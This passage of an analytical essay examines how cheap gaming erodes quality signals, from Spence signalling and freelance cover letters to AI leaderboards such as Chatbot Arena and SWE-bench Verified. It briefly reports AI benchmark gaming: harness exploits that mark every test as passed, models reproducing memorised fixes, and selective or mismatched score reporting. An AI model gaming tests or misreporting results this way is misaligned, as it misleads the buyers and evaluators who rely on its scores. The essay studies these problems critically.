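When *m* = 1, buyers who accept scores at face value (*β* = 1) will discover that each extra point was worth only half a point of quality. If they give scores less credit, sellers have less reason to game, and the scores become a little more accurate. Buyers' trust matches the score's accuracy at about 0.68. If gaming becomes ten times easier (*m* = 10), the matching point falls to 0.2. The score loses most of its value but keeps some, because buyers who discount it heavily leave sellers with less to gain from inflating it.

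Buyers could do better by giving scores even less weight than the evidence justifies. With *m* = 1, the best weight is about 0.59, which reduces buyers' average squared error by roughly 9% compared with 0.68. Frankel and Kartik show that the best weight is always lower than the one buyers would settle on by adjusting to the data. But someone has to stick to the lower weight. A search engine or a very large customer might, since sellers respond to its rules in particular. When many buyers compete, one that ignores usable information makes worse purchases than the others.

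Muddling doesn't always make a score less useful in practice. *Stakes and Signals* examines a natural experiment in Brazil, where similar students took the same test either as a low-stakes school assessment or as an entrance exam for the country's top universities. The gap between rich and poor students was wider on the entrance exam, which is consistent with wealthier students preparing for it. Yet the higher stakes made scores better predictors of how students did at university. Perhaps whatever makes students good at preparing for an exam also helps them once they get there. A similar benefit seems unlikely when someone games a benchmark with nine lines of code that make the harness report every test as passed.

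### When the bar rises

Cheaper imitation can also leave a signal just as accurate but make it more expensive for people who have the quality it signals. In Spence's example, suppose a tutoring service cuts the weaker workers' cost of education from *y* to 0.6*y* and does nothing for the able workers. To keep the weaker workers out, the requirement has to rise from 1 to about 1.67. Employers get no more information than before, but able workers now spend 0.83 on education, up from 0.5.

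Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, finds the same effect in a model where companies sell AI help to people trying to prove their ability, for instance through a written job application. In one example with two such companies, one improves its tool, and the quality of work needed to demonstrate high ability rises from 0.458 to 0.535, or about 17%. Employers identify everyone correctly before and after the improvement. Society ends up worse off because the extra work and the company's development spending outweigh the savings from the better tool.

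This solution works only if people can keep strengthening the signal. Applicants can always write a more impressive application, but no tool can score above 100% on a benchmark, and BenchJack's exploits already come close to that. Vaccari also assumes that able people need less effort than weaker ones even when both use AI, because they spend less time editing the result. Makers of good tools have no obvious similar advantage in breaking a benchmark's harness.

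How AI companies charge can matter as much as what their tools do. In Vaccari's model, weaker applicants save more effort by using AI, so they are the first to find a subscription worthwhile. Once subscribed, they can improve an application more easily than able applicants who still write by hand. This reverses Spence's condition, so a slightly better application is no evidence of ability. Able applicants could convince an employer with a much better application, but producing one may not be worth it to them, in which case both groups submit applications of the same quality. If at least two companies offer the same tool, they can end up dropping the subscription fee and charging only what each use costs them, and employers can again tell the groups apart.

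Vaccari's most surprising result is that employers can end up knowing less about applicants when they have more capacity to test them. Employers in the model can also ask for evidence that AI can't easily supply, such as a supervised work trial, but they have limited capacity to run trials. In Vaccari's example, 95% of applicants are able. With no trials, the AI company sells to the able applicants, who need a lot of written work to stand out, and employers can separate the groups. If a rule requires capacity for fairly long trials, which for a weaker applicant would cancel out 90% of the benefit of passing for able, able applicants no longer need much written work. The company then makes more money by helping weaker applicants keep up. Everyone submits the same evidence, and employers can't pick out the 5% who are weak.

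The reversal depends on a single AI company that can redesign its product and reset its prices in response to the trials. It also disappears once trials are long enough to deter weaker applicants without help from the written work. Still, buyers have reason to be careful with partial checks, because companies that sell ways to pass may respond to a modest test by changing their products or prices.

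Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026), in *AI and the Market for Signals*, examine what happens to people's skills, which Vaccari leaves out. In their model, work done early in a career both builds ability and demonstrates it, but workers can also buy AI output and submit it as their own. Employers may still be able to rank everyone correctly, even though anyone can buy output at the same price, because pay rises by exactly the price of the extra output and a worker gains nothing by buying more. This balance is delicate, and the model also has outcomes in which workers of different ability submit the same amount.

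Even when the ranking survives, the most able workers often have to work harder than they did before AI, because less able workers buy output and raise the standard. Workers who buy output put in less effort, and some learn less than they would if employers could see their ability directly. If workers can also sell their own output elsewhere and AI is abundant, what they submit no longer depends on their effort, and everyone tends to invest too little in skill. The equivalent in software would be the quality cutting Luu describes, with developers improving their products less because they can get a score more easily by other means.

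### What silence tells a buyer

When sellers can't make false claims, buyers can learn from what sellers leave out. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains this with boxes of apples. A closed box holds up to 100 apples, and only the seller knows how many. The seller can say nothing or truthfully say that the box holds "at least" some number. If the seller promises at least six, a careful buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven could have promised seven and charged more. The buyer likewise concludes that a box with no label is empty. Since buyers assume the lowest number the label allows, the seller may as well disclose the true number.

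Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same conclusion about a salesman who withholds information. Grossman's version applies even to a monopolist who will never see the customer again. If this conclusion held for technical claims, a ban on lying would be enough, and nobody would need to force sellers to publish their bad scores.

The argument holds only if buyers can check a claim at no cost after the sale and know that the seller knows the answer. Cheap gaming undermines the first condition. Grossman points out that buyers would treat a statement with no guarantee behind it as if the seller had said nothing. If a benchmark pass is easy to fake and hard to check, reporting one tells buyers nothing, even when a good seller reports it honestly, and buyers can't infer much from a competitor's silence.

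Letting developers choose their benchmarks undermines the second requirement, even if every score is genuine. A box of apples has only one number to report, so a blank label is suspicious. A tool could be put through dozens of tests, and its developer may never have run the one a buyer is wondering about. The buyer can't tell whether the tool failed that test or never took it. Some honest developers will have skipped it because it was expensive or had little to do with their product, so a developer hiding a bad score can claim to have done the same.

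Picking favourable results can then do as much harm as gaming. Suppose a bad tool has a 10% chance of passing any given benchmark by luck, and buyers are satisfied with a single pass. If the results are independent, a seller who can choose from nine benchmarks has a 61% chance of at least one pass. That is above the 60% limit in the dollar example, so good sellers would leave this market too, even though the seller hasn't faked anything.

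Buyers can make much of Grossman's argument hold again by choosing the test themselves. If every customer for coding tools asks for the same benchmark, run in the same way, a developer no longer has an innocent reason to withhold its score. But developers also gain the most from gaming a benchmark that every customer asks for.

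## What happened in a laboratory market and in hiring when quality signals weakened?

In hiring, the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 made one signal, the carefully tailored application letter, almost effortless to produce. Applicants previously had to read the job description and write the letter themselves, but afterwards a language model could do both in seconds. Two teams of economists have studied how employers responded, using internal data from Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for small jobs such as building a web page. The laboratory evidence comes from the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, in which buyers chose among good and bad AI systems.

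### The price of a tailored proposal

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) examined the 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024, with budgets of $30 to $250. Each application consists of a price and a short written proposal. They used a language model to score proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on whether the applicant had clearly read and understood that particular job. A proposal almost identical to another by the same applicant got no points for tailoring.

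Before ChatGPT, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored (roughly the typical gap between a proposal and the average one) helped an applicant as much as bidding $26 less. The average winning bid was $113. By the spring and summer of 2024, the same relative advantage was worth about $15. These figures cover the applications that employers probably looked at. Across all applications, its value fell from $25 to $11.

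The average proposal took only a minute and a half to write, but workers who spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers could see the result of that time in how well a proposal was tailored. Each extra point in the winning proposal's tailoring score went with a 1.7-percentage-point higher chance of a five-star finish. In 2024 Galdin and Silbert could no longer detect any such link. Among proposals written with an AI tool that Freelancer.com had introduced, those that took longer were less tailored. Employers were apparently still paying something for tailoring after it had stopped predicting good work.

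This is a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed over the same period, including the number of applicants, but the timing suggests that AI played a part. Tailoring began to matter less for hiring soon after ChatGPT appeared, and it mattered even less once the website had its own tool.

### Honest letters lost value too

Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied that tool more closely. Freelancer.com launched it in April 2023 without advance notice, and only for workers on its more expensive membership plans. Employers couldn't see who had used it. The data cover 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs over eight months. Cui and colleagues measured tailoring by the overlap in wording between letter and job post. Comparing workers with and without access, they estimated that using the tool raised tailoring by 1.3 standard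 deviations. Workers who had previously written generic letters gained the most, so strong and weak writers became harder to tell apart.

The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. A callback here means that an employer starts a private conversation with an applicant. Unlike the estimate of the effect on tailoring, the 52% figure compares the whole market before and after the tool appeared. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month earlier, so other AI may have caused some of the fall.

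Employers also gave less credit to letters written without the tool. For those letters, the link with callbacks fell by 36%, compared with 70% for letters written with it. Some of the letters written without the tool may have come from ChatGPT, but a worker who wrote every letter by hand would still have lost part of the reward for doing so. The link fell by 51% among employers who had hired on the site before and by 29% among those who hadn't.

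Employers turned instead to work histories. They gave a worker's reputation score 22% more weight when deciding whom to call back, although its weight in final offers didn't change noticeably. This is bad for workers with no previous job on the site, who made up 84% of applicants after ChatGPT's release in Galdin and Silbert's data. Histories may also be a poor substitute for letters. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and other visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the differences in the ability that letters used to reveal, though reputation does help predict five-star work.

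In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) ran experiments in which job candidates and entrepreneurs wrote pitches with and without ChatGPT. Employers and investors then judged the writers' expertise, which the researchers already knew. The writers' access to ChatGPT increased the evaluators' errors by 4–9% on average and raised their demand for more expensive evidence, such as background investigations, by 6–9%. But the judgments became more accurate when the writers came from non-English-speaking countries, because ChatGPT helped the experts among them more than the non-experts.

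It seems more common for weaker applicants to gain most, as *Labor market signals* (2026) reports from two field experiments with cover letters. The improved letters didn't bring more interview invitations, because most of the improvement was in standard passages that recruiters gave little weight. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they valued good human-written letters more.

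### A simulated market without proposals

Galdin and Silbert also estimated what would happen if proposals lost all their value as a signal. They built a model in which able workers find it easier to write good proposals, as in Spence's theory, and fitted it to data from before ChatGPT. They then simulated the market without proposals, where employers could still see each applicant's price, reputation and country.

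These employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Hiring fell most, by 24%, for able workers who also had high costs. Yet total surplus, the combined gain to employers and workers, fell by only 1%. The share of jobs filled slipped from 40.9% to 40.2%, and the average winning bid fell from $108 to $103.

The reshuffling is large because employers without proposals rely more on price, and able workers tend to charge more. Their costs are somewhat higher, perhaps because they have better uses for their time. These higher costs are also part of why the loss is small. Suppose an able programmer's work is worth $150 to an employer and takes time that the programmer values at $70, while a weaker programmer's work is worth $110 and takes time valued at $40. If the employer hires the weaker programmer, the work is worth $40 less,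 but the time is worth $30 less too, so the total gain falls only from $80 to $70.

Because prices fell in the simulation, workers bore the loss. Employers got worse work but paid less for it, and ended up less than 1% better off. Workers as a group were 4% worse off, even though they no longer had to spend time on proposals.

In the dollar example, the loss was much larger because nothing replaced the good tools that left. That can't happen in Galdin and Silbert's model, where the same workers keep applying however little they earn. In reality, able workers who win a fifth fewer jobs at lower prices might take their skills elsewhere. The 1% is therefore an estimate of the loss from worse matching among a fixed group of workers, and a market that good workers were leaving could lose far more.

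The model has other weaknesses. Galdin and Silbert couldn't observe ability directly, so they inferred it from workers' bids and the time they spent on proposals. They estimate that over a quarter of workers would pay to be hired, which they attribute to the value of building a reputation, a factor the model leaves out. The simulation also weakens the signal more than had happened by 2024, when about half of the premium for tailoring remained.

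### Did good workers leave?

Of the four signs of a lemons market, the Freelancer.com data clearly show only the shrinking premium. Trade held up fairly well. After ChatGPT's release, employers filled 3% fewer of the jobs they posted, and the average winning bid fell from $113 to $108. In the five months after the website introduced its own tool, Cui and colleagues saw no change in interviews, hiring or prices. These results are consistent with the simulation, in which hiring barely changes even when the signal disappears.

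There is little evidence on whether average quality changed. Workers completed about the same share of jobs before and after, but completion is a crude measure because an employer can accept mediocre work. A fall in hired workers' ability, like the one in the simulation, could easily go unnoticed.

Neither study tracked whether able workers left the site. The number of applicants for the jobs in Galdin and Silbert's sample rose from 92,000 before ChatGPT to 134,000 after it, but the total could have risen even if the best workers left. To find out, researchers would have to follow workers with strong records from before ChatGPT and see whether they stopped applying as the premium fell.

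The signs of congestion are clearer. The average job attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards. Galdin and Silbert estimate from employers' clicks that the number employers seriously considered rose only from about 12 to 17, so the share considered fell from roughly 41% to 27%. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin says that employers receive around 60 applications within a few minutes. An able worker can lose a job because the employer never gets to their application.

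### Buyers choosing among AI systems

The experiment by Erlei and colleagues tests buyers' behaviour more cleanly, because the researchers controlled how many systems were bad ("lemons") and what participants could see. Participants were not told the number of lemons, but they learned after each decision whether it was correct. The table shows the results for each condition. Earnings are per task of ten decisions, relative to the group with three lemons and no label, and adjusted for traits such as participants' attitude to risk. The delegation figures for three, six and nine lemons combine the groups with and without the label, because the label made no clear difference to delegation.

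| Lemons among ten systems | Information | Decisions given to AI | Lemons chosen when using AI | Earnings (coins) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | 60% | About 30% | 0 (baseline) |
| 3 | Accuracy label | 60% | Odds 91% lower | +36 |
| 6 | None | 48% | About 60% | −39 |
| 6 | Accuracy label | 48% | Odds 60% lower | −14 |
| 9 | None | 33% | About 90% | −58 |
| 9 | Accuracy label | 33% | Odds 55% lower | −51 |
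| 9 | Full | 58% | Very few | +35 |

When there was no label, people picked lemons about as often as if they had chosen at random. A third of the lemons also carried the label, so someone who always chose a labelled system would have picked a lemon one time in eight when the pool held three lemons, one time in three when it held six, and three times in four when it held nine.

In Erlei and colleagues' data, participants without a label earned 39 fewer coins per task when the number of lemons rose from three to six. The label recovered 25 of those coins, which suggests that its benefit was somewhat smaller than the researchers describe. They say it was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons. Full information helped more, since participants who had it earned about as much with nine lemons as participants with the label did with three.

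People used AI less when there were more lemons, but they adjusted too little. They were expected to be right about 55% of the time on their own. Without a label, a randomly chosen system would be right 67.5% of the time with three lemons, 45% with six and 22.5% with nine. Most people should have used AI for every decision when there were three lemons and for none when there were six or nine. Instead, they gave it 60%, 48% and 33% of their decisions. They overestimated the number of lemons when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine, and thirty rounds of feedback did little to correct this.

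Such errors could cause or delay a collapse in a market with real prices, because Akerlof's argument assumes that buyers estimate average quality correctly. In the dollar example, good sellers need a price of $70. If 70% of tools are good, the average tool is worth $76, but buyers who believe that only 60% are good will pay $68, and good sellers will leave a market that could have supported them. If only 40% are good, the average tool is worth $52, but buyers who believe that 65% are good will pay $72, so good sellers will stay and buyers will lose $20 on the average purchase.

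Even with full information, participants were reluctant to use AI, which cost them an average of 147 of the 810 coins they could have expected from always using the one good system. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as possible reasons, but didn't test these explanations.

Of the four signs, the experiment shows only that trade shrinks as lemons become more common. It can't show the other three because prices were fixed and no sellers made choices.

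### Are cover letters like benchmark scores?

A cover letter, like a benchmark score, helps a buyer judge quality before paying, and the buyer often can't tell how the seller produced it. In both cases, easy access to AI help can benefit the weakest sellers most. If an exploit raises every tool's score to nearly 100%, a tool that would honestly have scored 30% gains far more than one that would have scored 90%. Cowgill and colleagues would expect judgments to become less accurate in this situation.

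But a benchmark score can contain information that a cover letter never had. Galdin and Silbert argue that a proposal written in under two minutes reveals nothing about ability by itself. Proposals were useful only because able workers were more likely to make the effort. A coding assistant that fixes 80 real bugs under fair conditions has shown that it can fix bugs, so the benchmark stays informative even when fixing them takes little effort. Designers can also repair at least some of the flaws that let a bad tool fake the result. Employers can do little to restore the old value of a cover letter except make applicants write it under supervision.

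In other ways, buyers of AI systems may be worse off than employers on Freelancer.com. The website shows every worker's past jobs and ratings, which employers could still use when letters lost value. Cui and colleagues warn that the damage could be greater where such records are missing, as with people looking for their first job. A newly released AI model similarly lacks a track record. Most jobs on Freelancer.com also cost little and end within days, so a bad choice does limited harm. A company may build its work around an AI system for months before discovering its faults.

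The discount on honest letters could easily carry over to benchmarks, because it requires only that buyers can't tell honest results from faked ones.

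## Do AI leaderboards still tell buyers anything?

AI leaderboards can still help buyers rule out weak models, but they are a poor guide to which of the top few is best. Two of the most widely quoted, Chatbot Arena and SWE-bench Verified, lost much of their credibility between April 2025 and February 2026, for different reasons. Buyers seem to have turned to other evidence, and there is little sign that they bought less AI.

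### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena shows a user two anonymous answers to the same question and asks which is better. A statistical model turns millions of these votes into scores. Ignoring ties, a model that is *d* points ahead of another should win

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

of the contests between them. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 17 points means winning about 52%.

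Users make up the questions as they go, so a developer can't simply memorise the answers. But it can enter many versions of a model and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million contests and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. It found that the operators let some developers test unreleased versions privately without having to publish the scores. In the first three months of 2025, Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard, Google had 10 and the start-up Reka had one.

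To measure how much this could raise a score, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gap between the identical copies was ordinary statistical noise. It was right, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. But noise makes private testing advantageous, because with margins that wide, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

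LMArena estimates the effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. The paper's much larger figures are weak evidence. They come from a simulation, and the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. As LMArena points out, the result depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose.

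A bias of 10 or 20 points hardly matters to users, who would prefer the model's answers perhaps 53 times in 100 instead of 50. It matters far more to the developer, because it can move the model up several places in the ranking on launch day, when the press is paying attention and few new votes have come in.

The more serious disagreement is about versions that really differ. LMArena argues that any sizeable gain must come from a better model. The Decoder quotes LMArena's operators as saying that if private testing helps developers suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". This is a good defence if voters prefer what buyers need. If voters also reward charm or length, a developer with 27 attempts can pick the most charming version, and its score will stay high as new votes come in.

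Singh and colleagues also showed that a developer can train for this kind of test. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's final training from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to live voting. Developers also had unequal access to Arena data. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth, while the developers of 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received less than a third between them.

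Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The paper recommended that LMArena publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a developer could test at once, suggesting three. LMArena continued to publish results only for publicly available models. It said that every developer could test multiple versions, as far as capacity allowed, and that its policy had been public since March 2024. But if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, LMArena planned to mark the score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in.

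### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's 27 private versions came before it launched its Llama 4 models in April 2025. One of those models, Llama 4 Maverick, entered the Arena in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta released a different version of Maverick to the public.

LMArena said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta had partly disclosed this in its launch announcement, also quoted by Willison, which attributed the score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version". Many readers evidently took it for the released model's score.

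LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests. The Decoder (2025) reports that the experimental version gave longer and more heavily formatted answers and often used emoticons. AiNews reports that when LMArena tested the public version, that version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Voters did prefer the experimental version, but buyers couldn't get it.

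Some critics also accused Meta of training Llama 4 on benchmark questions. An executive denied this at the time, but Fortune (2026) still mentioned the dispute fifteen months later when it covered a new Meta model. In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, confirmed a different charge. According to The Decoder, he said the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. No single version had earned all the scores, so a buyer who added them up would not have been judging any actual model.

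### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified had problems that no single seller caused. Each of its 500 tasks gives a model a bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and runs tests on the model's fix. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 tasks from an earlier version and discarded the faulty ones. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and urged other developers to do the same (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

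OpenAI had audited 138 of the tasks, all of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in about 82 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. One test, for instance, required a function called get_annotation, which the bug report didn't mention, so a correct fix under another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description didn't mention. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

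The 59.4% applies only to these difficult tasks. The faults OpenAI found affect about 16% of the whole benchmark, but it did not audit the other 362 tasks.

OpenAI also checked for contamination by having GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task to find memorized material. All three reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the task description for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning referred to an option that the project had added in a later release.

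Faulty tests lower a score and contamination raises it, but the two don't cancel out. A model that has memorized the official fix can supply the name that a faulty test requires. Faulty tasks therefore reward memorization over skill, and they matter most when comparing the best models, which have already solved nearly all the other tasks.

By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 topped the leaderboard with 95%, or 475 of 500 tasks, according to Digital Applied's *SWE-bench in 2026* (2026). Even if the model passed all 418 tasks outside the group OpenAI found faulty, it must also have passed at least 57 of the 82 in that group, which OpenAI's reviewers had judged extremely difficult or impossible. It may have remembered the fixes or become very good at guessing what the original programmers did, and a buyer can't tell which from the score.

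OpenAI competes with the other companies on this leaderboard, so it had a stake in how people viewed the results, but its evidence counted against its own models too. The research organisation Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed". Sellers kept quoting the benchmark anyway. Digital Applied, a marketing agency, found that 99 of the 100 scores on the leaderboard in June came from the models' developers.

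OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, in which it found fewer and milder cases of contamination. BenchJack later exploited flaws in that benchmark's harness too, although repairs removed most of them.

### Choosing what to report

Retiring a bad benchmark helps buyers only if sellers move to a common replacement. In 2025 they were far from agreeing on one. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers the 231 benchmarks that 11 AI developers highlighted when announcing 139 model releases that year. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release.

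Even the most popular benchmark, the mathematics test AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the releases analysed. The tenth most popular appeared in about a quarter. A buyer comparing two new models will often find that their announcements have few benchmarks in common.

Developers also described the same benchmark in different ways. LiveCodeBench is designed to test coding, but only 53.7% of the releases that highlighted it presented it as a coding test. Others presented it as a test of reasoning or of the ability to act as an agent. Thirty-six of the benchmarks came wholly or partly from a developer that then used them to promote its own models. OpenAI highlighted ten of its own.

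This is consistent with selective reporting, but it doesn't prove that developers were hiding bad results. Baack and colleagues recorded what each announcement highlighted and couldn't tell which other tests the developer had run. Companies have honest reasons to choose different benchmarks, such as focusing on models small enough to run on a phone or switching to a better test released midyear. Either way, buyers can't infer much from a missing score.

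Criticism of a benchmark did little to discourage sellers from citing it. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark made up of very hard academic questions. In July 2025 the research group FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions it reviewed in the benchmark had official answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the developers' mentions of the benchmark in 2025 came after that report.

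### One model, two scores

Even when a buyer finds two models with scores on the same benchmark, those scores may come from different setups, which can shift them by more than the gap between the models.

| Model and benchmark | Higher score | Lower score | Difference in method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | 100% | 70.3% | A setup adapted for OpenAI's models, or the standard one |
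| Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond | 93.18% | 55.56% | Another model answers the questions it refuses, or refusals count as failures |
| Claude Opus 5 on AutomationBench | 50.3% | 26.9% | Meta's figure, or Anthropic's |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on AutomationBench | 46.7% | 19.6% | Meta's figure, or Anthropic's |
| Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0 | 75.4% | 68.3% | Anthropic's figure, or Meta's |

*Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI-3, verified both of the GPT-6.2 Astra results, so neither is false. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz's review of a rival model, gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 79% on the standard setup. Buyers will therefore see Anthropic's model ahead by almost nine points if they compare the two on that setup, but OpenAI's ahead by 21 points if they compare the headline figures.

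Claude Fable 5's safety rules made it refuse many of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond, so its rank depended on how refusals were handled. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that it ranked second when an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the refused questions, and 94th when refusals counted as wrong answers. The lower ranking is the better guide for a chemist who has turned off the fallback to Opus 4.8. Neither ranking matters much to someone writing contracts, and the model's overall score on the group of tests that includes GPQA Diamond changed by only about a fifth of a point.

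### The dispute over Muse Spark 1.3

In the first week of September 2026, four companies announced new models and reported their scores on the coding benchmark DeepSWE. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 75.4%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 74.1%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.7% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 67.4%. At face value, these scores made Meta's model the best coder of the four.

Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, traced the sources of the scores in AI companies' tables. The companies tested their own new models but often copied rivals' scores from public leaderboards or from each other's announcements. One row of OpenAI's table repeated four figures from Anthropic's in the same order. Google and Meta both disclosed that they copied rivals' scores.

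Copying a published score is reasonable if the test conditions match, but Marie objects that they often don't. The new model is tested afresh with the latest harness and the highest effort setting, while its rivals may appear with older results from lower settings. This favours the company publishing the table, even if no one fakes a number. But it doesn't explain why Meta reported an AutomationBench score for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 that was almost twice the one Anthropic had reported.

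Buyers had another reason to be careful with the 75.4%. Muse Spark 1.3 reached that score in a "max reasoning" mode that most customers could not yet use. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) said this mode would follow after more safety testing. As with Llama 4 Maverick, a careful reader could find out that the best score belonged to a different version from the one on sale.

Independent tests were less flattering, but not damning. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave the version on sale 61 points on its general index of model ability, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and behind Fable 5.1, which scored 66, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding* (2026). The restricted version, which buyers couldn't use, scored only one point higher and came third overall, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits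 Third Overall* (2026). MindStudio's *Meta Muse Spark 1.3* is more critical and describes the model's practical results as weak, but MindStudio sells AI tools, and a few hands-on trials by a vendor are thin evidence against a large benchmark.

Artificial Analysis also found that the average cost of its tasks rose from $0.40 with the previous version to $0.55, mainly because the new model read more text along the way. Meta's headline claims could easily obscure this increase, since the company left its prices unchanged and said the model used about 25% fewer tokens in Meta's own coding work.

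### When the order survives

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt has made the best case for continuing to use benchmarks. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning", and Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes his work on why they drove progress despite their faults. A central part of his answer is that a benchmark can give every model an inaccurate score and still rank the models correctly. A buyer choosing between products often needs only the ranking.

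The classic evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers used for years to compare image-recognition systems. By 2019 they had tuned so many systems on the same test images that the scores were suspect. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set by following the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new images, but the ranking of the systems stayed nearly the same.

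The AutomationBench figures show something similar on a very small scale. Meta's scores for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are around twice Anthropic's scores for the same models, but Opus 5 is ahead in both companies' tables.

This works when all sellers inflate their scores by about the same amount. Researchers using ImageNet shared methods and public data, so no group had much more opportunity than the others to tune its system to the test. On Chatbot Arena, some sellers had much more opportunity than others. In another of Singh and colleagues' simulations, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because its developer could test many versions while the stronger family's developer entered only one.

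*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) compared older and newer language models on two popular benchmarks of knowledge and mathematics. The newer models scored higher than older ones trained with similar amounts of computing. That advantage largely disappeared when the researchers gave every model the same training on similar tasks before testing it, so much of the apparent progress came from differences in preparation. Equal preparation makes the comparison fair, but it requires retraining each model, which buyers often can't do with closed commercial products.

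Uneven gaming matters more when models are close in quality. Suppose gaming inflates each seller's score by an amount that varies independently around the same average, with a standard deviation of three points. If one model is really 20 points better than another, the leaderboard will almost never reverse them. If it is two points better, the worse model will rank higher about 32% of the time. The three-point figure is invented, but similar figures produce the same pattern. A buyer can use such a leaderboard to discard the bottom half, but can't rely on the order of the top five.

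Sellers advertise the order of the top five, but only about eight points separated the first and last of the four models in the September dispute.

### What buyers did

Nobody seems to have measured whether the premium for a high score has shrunk, and the available cases are hard to interpret. Muse Spark 1.3 matched leading models from OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic at a lower price, according to LeMagIT's *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), yet Meta still had to persuade cloud companies to offer it and their customers to use it. That is consistent with buyers giving less weight to scores, perhaps especially Meta's after Llama 4. But customers also have ordinary reasons to stay with a supplier they know, and Meta was pricing low on purpose. In July, Fortune quoted a post in which Mark Zuckerberg said the aim was strong models "at very low cost".

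Market shares also suggest that scores are only part of a buyer's decision. Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* surveyed about 150 technical leaders and put Anthropic's share of business use at 32%, OpenAI's at 25% and Google's at 20%, although Google's model had led Chatbot Arena that April. Respondents said they cared more about performance than price, but only 11% had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier. Menlo is a large investor in Anthropic, so its ranking of the companies deserves some caution.

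Some buyers now produce their own scores. In September 2026 Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular tool for building websites, published scores and running costs for 17 models on its own programming tasks. Scores ranged from 65% to 92%. Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first place, although it scored the lowest of the four on DeepSWE that week. A company whose programmers use Rails would learn more from these results than from any of the four launch announcements.

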